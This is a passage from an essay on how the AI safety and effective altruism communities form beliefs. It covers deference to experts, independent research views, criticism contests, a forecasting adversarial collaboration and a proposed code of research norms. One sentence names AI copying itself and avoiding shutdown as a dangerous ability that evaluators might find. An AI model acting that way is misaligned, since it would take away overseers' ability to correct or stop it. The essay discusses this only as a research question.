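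Benson-Tilsen collected more techniques of this kind in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). He wants people to separate what they add to an opinion from what they are repeating from others. Someone who says that alignment is hard might mean that every expert whose writing makes sense to them thinks so, and that they have never tried it themselves. Their own contribution is then a judgement about whose writing makes sense, and the listener can decide how much to trust that judgement.

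Another technique addresses the expectation in some communities that people either defend a claim in debate or give it up. Someone who holds the claim on trust then has to do a lot of research, pretend to have reasons, or leave. Benson-Tilsen suggests that they instead say whom they trust on the subject, and that anyone who wants to change their mind should debate that person. They can also say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as a serious error in the person's published case. He wants people to keep a record, preferably public, of how well the people they trust have done.

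This puts more work on people like Carol, who may never have asked anyone to follow her, but Cotton-Barratt thought much of the responsibility did belong with such people. In *Deferring*, he asked those in authority to say whether they want others to follow a plan or to act on their own judgement. He also advised employees to tell their boss when they are doing something only because the boss asked and think another option is better. The boss may then explain the plan or notice a mistake in it.

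These habits take little time, but they can be embarrassing. Benson-Tilsen thinks people leave out their sources partly to sound clever. He would like listeners to treat open deference as respectable, though less admirable than original work, and to think worst of people who defer while pretending not to.

The habit does not seem to have spread far. Three years after Clarke's essay, Benson-Tilsen still wished, in *The problem of graceful deference*, that people who expected AGI very soon would admit when their main reason was that everyone else seemed to expect it. He used his own techniques only "a bit". He had also mentored many newcomers at MIRI, MATS and similar programmes, who went round workshops asking established researchers what was important. He never found a way to show them that they were collecting a consensus to defer to. This is one person's experience, but he was trying harder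 than most to change how people defer.

### Borrowed reasons

Disclosure works only if people know why they believe things. One of Clarke's readers warned that people may mistake borrowed reasons for their own. If they do, they will sincerely report borrowed views as independent impressions.

Benson-Tilsen lists some warning signs of deference. You may be deferring if you think of an idea as belonging to a particular person, would be nervous about saying the opposite, or can't easily think of the evidence for it or of anything that would change your mind. None of these signs is proof, and a quick learner who is deferring could memorise enough supporting detail to show none of them.

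Another of Clarke's readers pointed out that people also move away from views because of who holds them. If Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, says that those methods can't produce general intelligence, people who distrust him may become more confident that the methods can. Someone who discloses only whom they trust leaves out this influence.

A third reader suggested an experiment that could measure some of this. Researchers would ask people how likely a claim is, show them another person's estimate, and ask again. If the two people's evidence is independent, researchers could compare the second answer with the result of multiplying their odds. The reader thought such a survey would be easy and cheap. It would show how much people change their answers, and researchers could vary who gave the estimate and whether it came with reasons, to see which made the difference.

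### Does every researcher need their own view?

An obvious remedy for too much deference is to tell newcomers to think for themselves. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, received this advice and found it so stressful that he almost gave up on the field. He writes in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that he thought he had to settle before he graduated whether AI was dangerous and which research would help, although many clever people had failed to agree on either. He eventually tried three internships, took a job at Anthropic, and found that his views developed gradually while he worked.

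Nanda doubted that independent thinking makes most people more accurate. In *Concrete advice for forming inside views on AI safety*, he suggested listing five respected alignment researchers and either adopting their majority view or choosing one at random and believing everything that person believes. He predicted that both methods would do better than most people's own views. He uses "inside view" to mean roughly an independent impression with a worked-out argument behind it. He valued his own mainly because he found it hard to work on something he didn't believe in. He accepted that independent views protect a community against information cascades, but didn't think this deserved more than 5% of his effort.

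Rohin Shah replied that Nanda had left out the best reason to form a view, which is that it makes research better. He imagined Bob, a newcomer, asking Alice, an expert, what to work on. Alice says "robustness", which means making AI behave well in unfamiliar conditions, but the word conveys almost none of what she knows about which kinds of robustness would help. If Bob starts at once, he may have a 1% chance of producing something valuable. Suppose he instead thinks it through and comes to prefer a different problem, how to stop an AI changing its surroundings more than it needs to, where he has a 50% chance. Alice is probably right about which problem matters more, but Bob should still choose his own unless hers is more than 50 times as valuable.

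Shah's figures are invented, and he admitted that Bob might do even better by carrying out Alice's plan if she had time to supervise him. Nanda agreed with most of this. He had been writing partly for people in policy or administration, who had also felt pushed to form a complete view. Shah thought they only needed to understand the arguments well enough to answer unfamiliar questions sensibly. Nanda guessed that 40% of people who try to form their own view suffer as he did.

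Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, had already suggested a compromise, borrowed from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user who hasn't yet proved a step can write "sorry", and Lean will accept the step for now and check the rest. Shlegeris wanted people to know where the "sorrys" are in their own beliefs. Someone may write "because Nick Bostrom says so" beside one step and still believe the conclusion, as long as they remember that this step rests on trust.

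He had learned this from his own experience. A short argument about superintelligence had convinced him that AI safety research was useful. He noticed only later that the argument assumed, among other things, that people could do such research before they knew how anyone would build advanced AI. He came to think there were good answers to this and the other objections to it, but he hadn't known them when he was first convinced. He also once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would help if it went as well as possible, and the researcher had not really thought about it.

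Shlegeris also thought that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Richard Ngo replied that this isn't true wherever the whole movement is wrong, because its most experienced members will then be the most wrong, and nobody inside will notice. He also thought it odd to consider only deference to other effective altruists.

Shlegeris's compromise seems the most practical of these proposals, because people can do it in an afternoon and then return to their work. But Nanda probably undervalued how much independent thinkers help everyone else. The vote he proposed among five researchers is informative only if those five didn't form their views by deferring to one another. Independent thinking mostly benefits people who defer later, so each person has too little reason to do it.

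All the evidence on whether it helps researchers to form their own views comes from personal accounts. Nobody has compared the work of researchers who did so with that of similar researchers who didn't. Some people also try and fail. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a data scientist describes studying the arguments without reaching a coherent opinion.

### Checking one claim to the bottom

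A person who can't investigate everything can still investigate one thing properly. Karnofsky's *Minimal-trust investigations* describes how someone can stop relying on other people's judgement about a claim and study it until they can keep up with experts on that narrow point. He did this at GiveWell for the claim that insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria.

The usual case for bed nets rested on randomised trials. A respected review of these trials concluded that nets saved 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Karnofsky read the review and many of the original studies, and found that in some trials staff had visited homes every day or every week to check that people were using their nets, which charities don't do. The last trial had finished in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Mosquitoes might also have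 become resistant to the insecticide since then.

He and his colleagues therefore looked for evidence on how people use nets today. Some experts told them that malaria fell wherever charities distributed nets. But at least one set of figures cited as evidence for this were estimates from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria.

The case for bed nets mostly held up. Karnofsky concluded that people were probably using 60% to 80% of them as intended, about the same share as in the original trials, but he remained worried about insecticide resistance. He said most such investigations leave him with more doubt than this one did.

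The method takes so long that Karnofsky still holds 99% of his beliefs on trust. He uses the investigations partly to decide whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject, looks for people who reason well about that part, and then relies on them for the rest. This can fail if an outsider misunderstands the part they chose, or if a good expert has never studied that part.

This method would have been hard to apply to early AI safety. Karnofsky could trace the claim about nets back to trials and household surveys, but tracing the claim about an intelligence explosion would have led to a few facts about evolution and computer chess, and then to a judgement about what they implied. He finds philosophy comparatively quick to investigate, because readers can assess the arguments and thought experiments for themselves. Readers could also assess much of the early writing on superintelligence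 this way, but they had no independent result to check their judgement against. Karnofsky said he would like to try the method on AI by building a model to repeat an important experiment, but this was hardly an option before 2016.

A version that took much less effort would have worked even then. When one person criticises another for saying something, Karnofsky sometimes looks up the original, and he has been surprised by how often the critic got it wrong. Anyone could have checked claims about what Yudkowsky believed in the same way.

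### Paying people to disagree

In 2022, organisers on the Effective Altruism Forum offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement's ideas and work, and received 341 entries. One of the top prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report on AI timelines, so the contest produced a careful examination of work that many people were taking on trust.

The blogger Scott Alexander was sceptical of this enthusiasm for criticism. He thought people enjoy hearing their whole movement attacked in general terms because nobody in particular has to change. He considered specific complaints about someone's work more useful and much less welcome. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the contest's rules took many of the movement's basic assumptions for granted.

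Open Philanthropy ran its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. One first prize went to an essay arguing that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be higher than they were. The other first prize went to an essay criticizing the comparison between AI training and human evolution. Both essays disputed arguments or forecasts common in the community, which is some evidence that the judges didn't simply reward agreement.

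But the contest's judges worked for Open Philanthropy, and they ranked essays by how much they informed the judges' own thinking. An essay that challenged an assumption they all shared could rank highly only if it persuaded them. Contests also attract people who already read the community's websites and can spend time on a long essay that may earn nothing. The number of entries is evidence that critics will come forward for money, but not that anyone made a different decision afterwards.

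### Eight weeks of argument

After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and measured whether participants changed their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 22 people, some sceptical about the risk and some worried, spent April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

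| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 specialists | 11 specialists |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI will outdo people at most valuable mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
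| Year in which AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the groups' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Without a similar group that followed the news but didn't debate, nobody can tell how much the debate contributed.

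Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. They also largely agreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered a poor way to predict the future.

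Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. Their estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. At least half of each group had a question about as informative as this, but the two groups mostly had different questions.

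The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A demonstration would worry the sceptics more than any theory had, and several years without one would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

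Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants were more likely to take such a change as a sign of important new information than to simply defer to their peers.

The project largely failed to produce agreement. It was more useful for making beliefs testable, because both groups wrote down in advance what should change their beliefs, which critics had long asked MIRI to do. Most of the questions will have answers in 2030, though those answers may be of little help in predicting the rest of the century. Open Philanthropy funded the project and its staff helped find the concerned participants, who may therefore have been more typical of the funder's own circle than of specialists in general.

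Such stubbornness is common in other subjects too, though perhaps not to this degree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in similar projects there. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many thought they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Participants in a debate about AI in 2100 can't learn this in the same way, because they can't run an experiment that both sides accept.

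### Journals, donors and wider reform

In 2025, the journal *Risk Analysis* also published a version of the Forecasting Research Institute's study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, more than two years after the debates ended.

Peer review might have caught some of the community's mistakes, such as reinventing old methods, if the reviewers had known the earlier work. But it is unreliable. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers also couldn't have tested the main theories of early AI safety any better than the theorists could. They could have asked for clearer definitions and language that outsiders understood, which would probably have helped more.

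More varied funding addresses a different problem, since a researcher with several possible donors risks less by displeasing one of them. Bankman-Fried's foundation briefly became a second large source of money for AI safety, but it collapsed along with his companies in November 2022. Government grants, including those from Britain's AI Security Institute, have since added another source. It is unknown whether researchers with more choice of funders have become more willing to disagree.

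*Doing EA Better* (2023), an essay published two months after that collapse under the pseudonym ConcernedEAs, proposed the widest set of reforms. It said that many people who agreed with its views kept quiet for fear of losing jobs and grants. It argued that effective altruists welcomed shallow criticism but resisted criticism of their basic assumptions or leaders. It recommended that they consult more outside experts, read beyond their own blogs, rely less on a few very rich donors, and give ordinary members some say over how the movement spends its money.

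The last proposal, putting large donors' money to a vote, met the most direct resistance. Nick Whitaker replied on the forum that the community does not own its donors' money, that donors who disliked the members' choices could give elsewhere, and that a movement anyone can join has no obvious list of voters. This is a strong objection, but it does not apply to most of the other proposals, such as asking an outside expert to check a report, which requires nobody's permission.

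The essay was hard to act on because it made dozens of recommendations to a movement with no central authority, and often nobody in particular was responsible for carrying them out. Testing one or two, such as having outsiders assess a random sample of grants, would have provided better evidence than another debate about all of them.

### A code for alignment research

The most detailed recent proposal is *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), by Navaie of Lancaster University. Navaie wants journals, funders and laboratories to judge safety research by eight principles, so that outsiders can reconstruct a claim, challenge it and see how it has changed. Meeting the principles doesn't guarantee that a paper is right or certify that any AI system is safe.

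Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 (no sign of a practice) to 2 (fully meets the standard). The averages below combine Navaie's separate results for four kinds of research.

| Principle | What researchers should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Release code, data and tests, or explain what they are withholding | 0.6 |
| Full reporting | Report failures, funding and conflicts of interest | 0.0 |
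| Proportionate claims | Claim no more than the evidence supports | 1.0 |
| Independent verification | Let a separate team try to repeat or break the result | 0.6 |
| Care of materials | Keep data and programs available in labelled versions | 0.4 |
| Red-teaming | Search systematically for ways the system could fail | 0.5 |
| Accounting for uncertainty | Keep a list of assumptions, unknowns and remaining risks | 0.0 |
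| Relevance to decisions | Say what the result does and does not justify doing | 1.0 |

The scores are only a first trial of the method. Navaie chose the papers by hand and scored most of them alone. A second person scored three of the papers and gave the same score as Navaie 83% of the time. The proposal is also inconsistent in two places. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but its average score was between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. Navaie also describes the eighth principle in one place as "epistemic hygiene", which means spotting bias and labelling speculation, and in another as relevance to decisions.

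In a separate pilot, Navaie read ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an outside team's attempt to repeat or attack its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such an attempt could be as high as 28%. Navaie is checking at least 30 papers, with a second reader, to get a better estimate.

Parts of Navaie's code would have suited early AI safety well. A committee with at least one outside member would have to approve MIRI's decision to keep results secret. A public note would have to list what kind of material was withheld, who had approved this and when they would reconsider. Vetted outsiders could sometimes see the work. The public would still not know what MIRI had found, but it would no longer have to rely on MIRI's own judgment that secrecy was justified.

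The code is stricter for claims on which more depends. For early conceptual work, researchers need only label their guesses, keep a short list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Yudkowsky could easily have done all of this in 2008. The full code applies to claims that people use to justify releasing an AI system or making policy. That includes an argument for halting AI development, but if the argument rests on a thought experiment, nobody can replicate it. The nearest equivalent to replication would be to pay capable opponents to look for errors in the argument and publish what they find. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

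If only one company adopted the code, it would pay for checks that its competitors avoided, so Navaie expects the code to spread only if journals, funders or regulators require it. Companies might also learn to produce impressive paperwork with little substance. One safeguard is to choose by lottery which important claims an outside team will check, so that a company can't offer only its strongest. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a step towards outside checking, but Anthropic kept the power to block the review on misalignment.

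Navaie calls the code a proposal, "not a validated intervention", and sets out how to test it. Researchers would first check whether independent scorers agree, then whether findings from high-scoring papers replicate more often. Finally, a journal, funder or laboratory would apply the code to one group of projects and compare the results with those of a group working under the existing rules.
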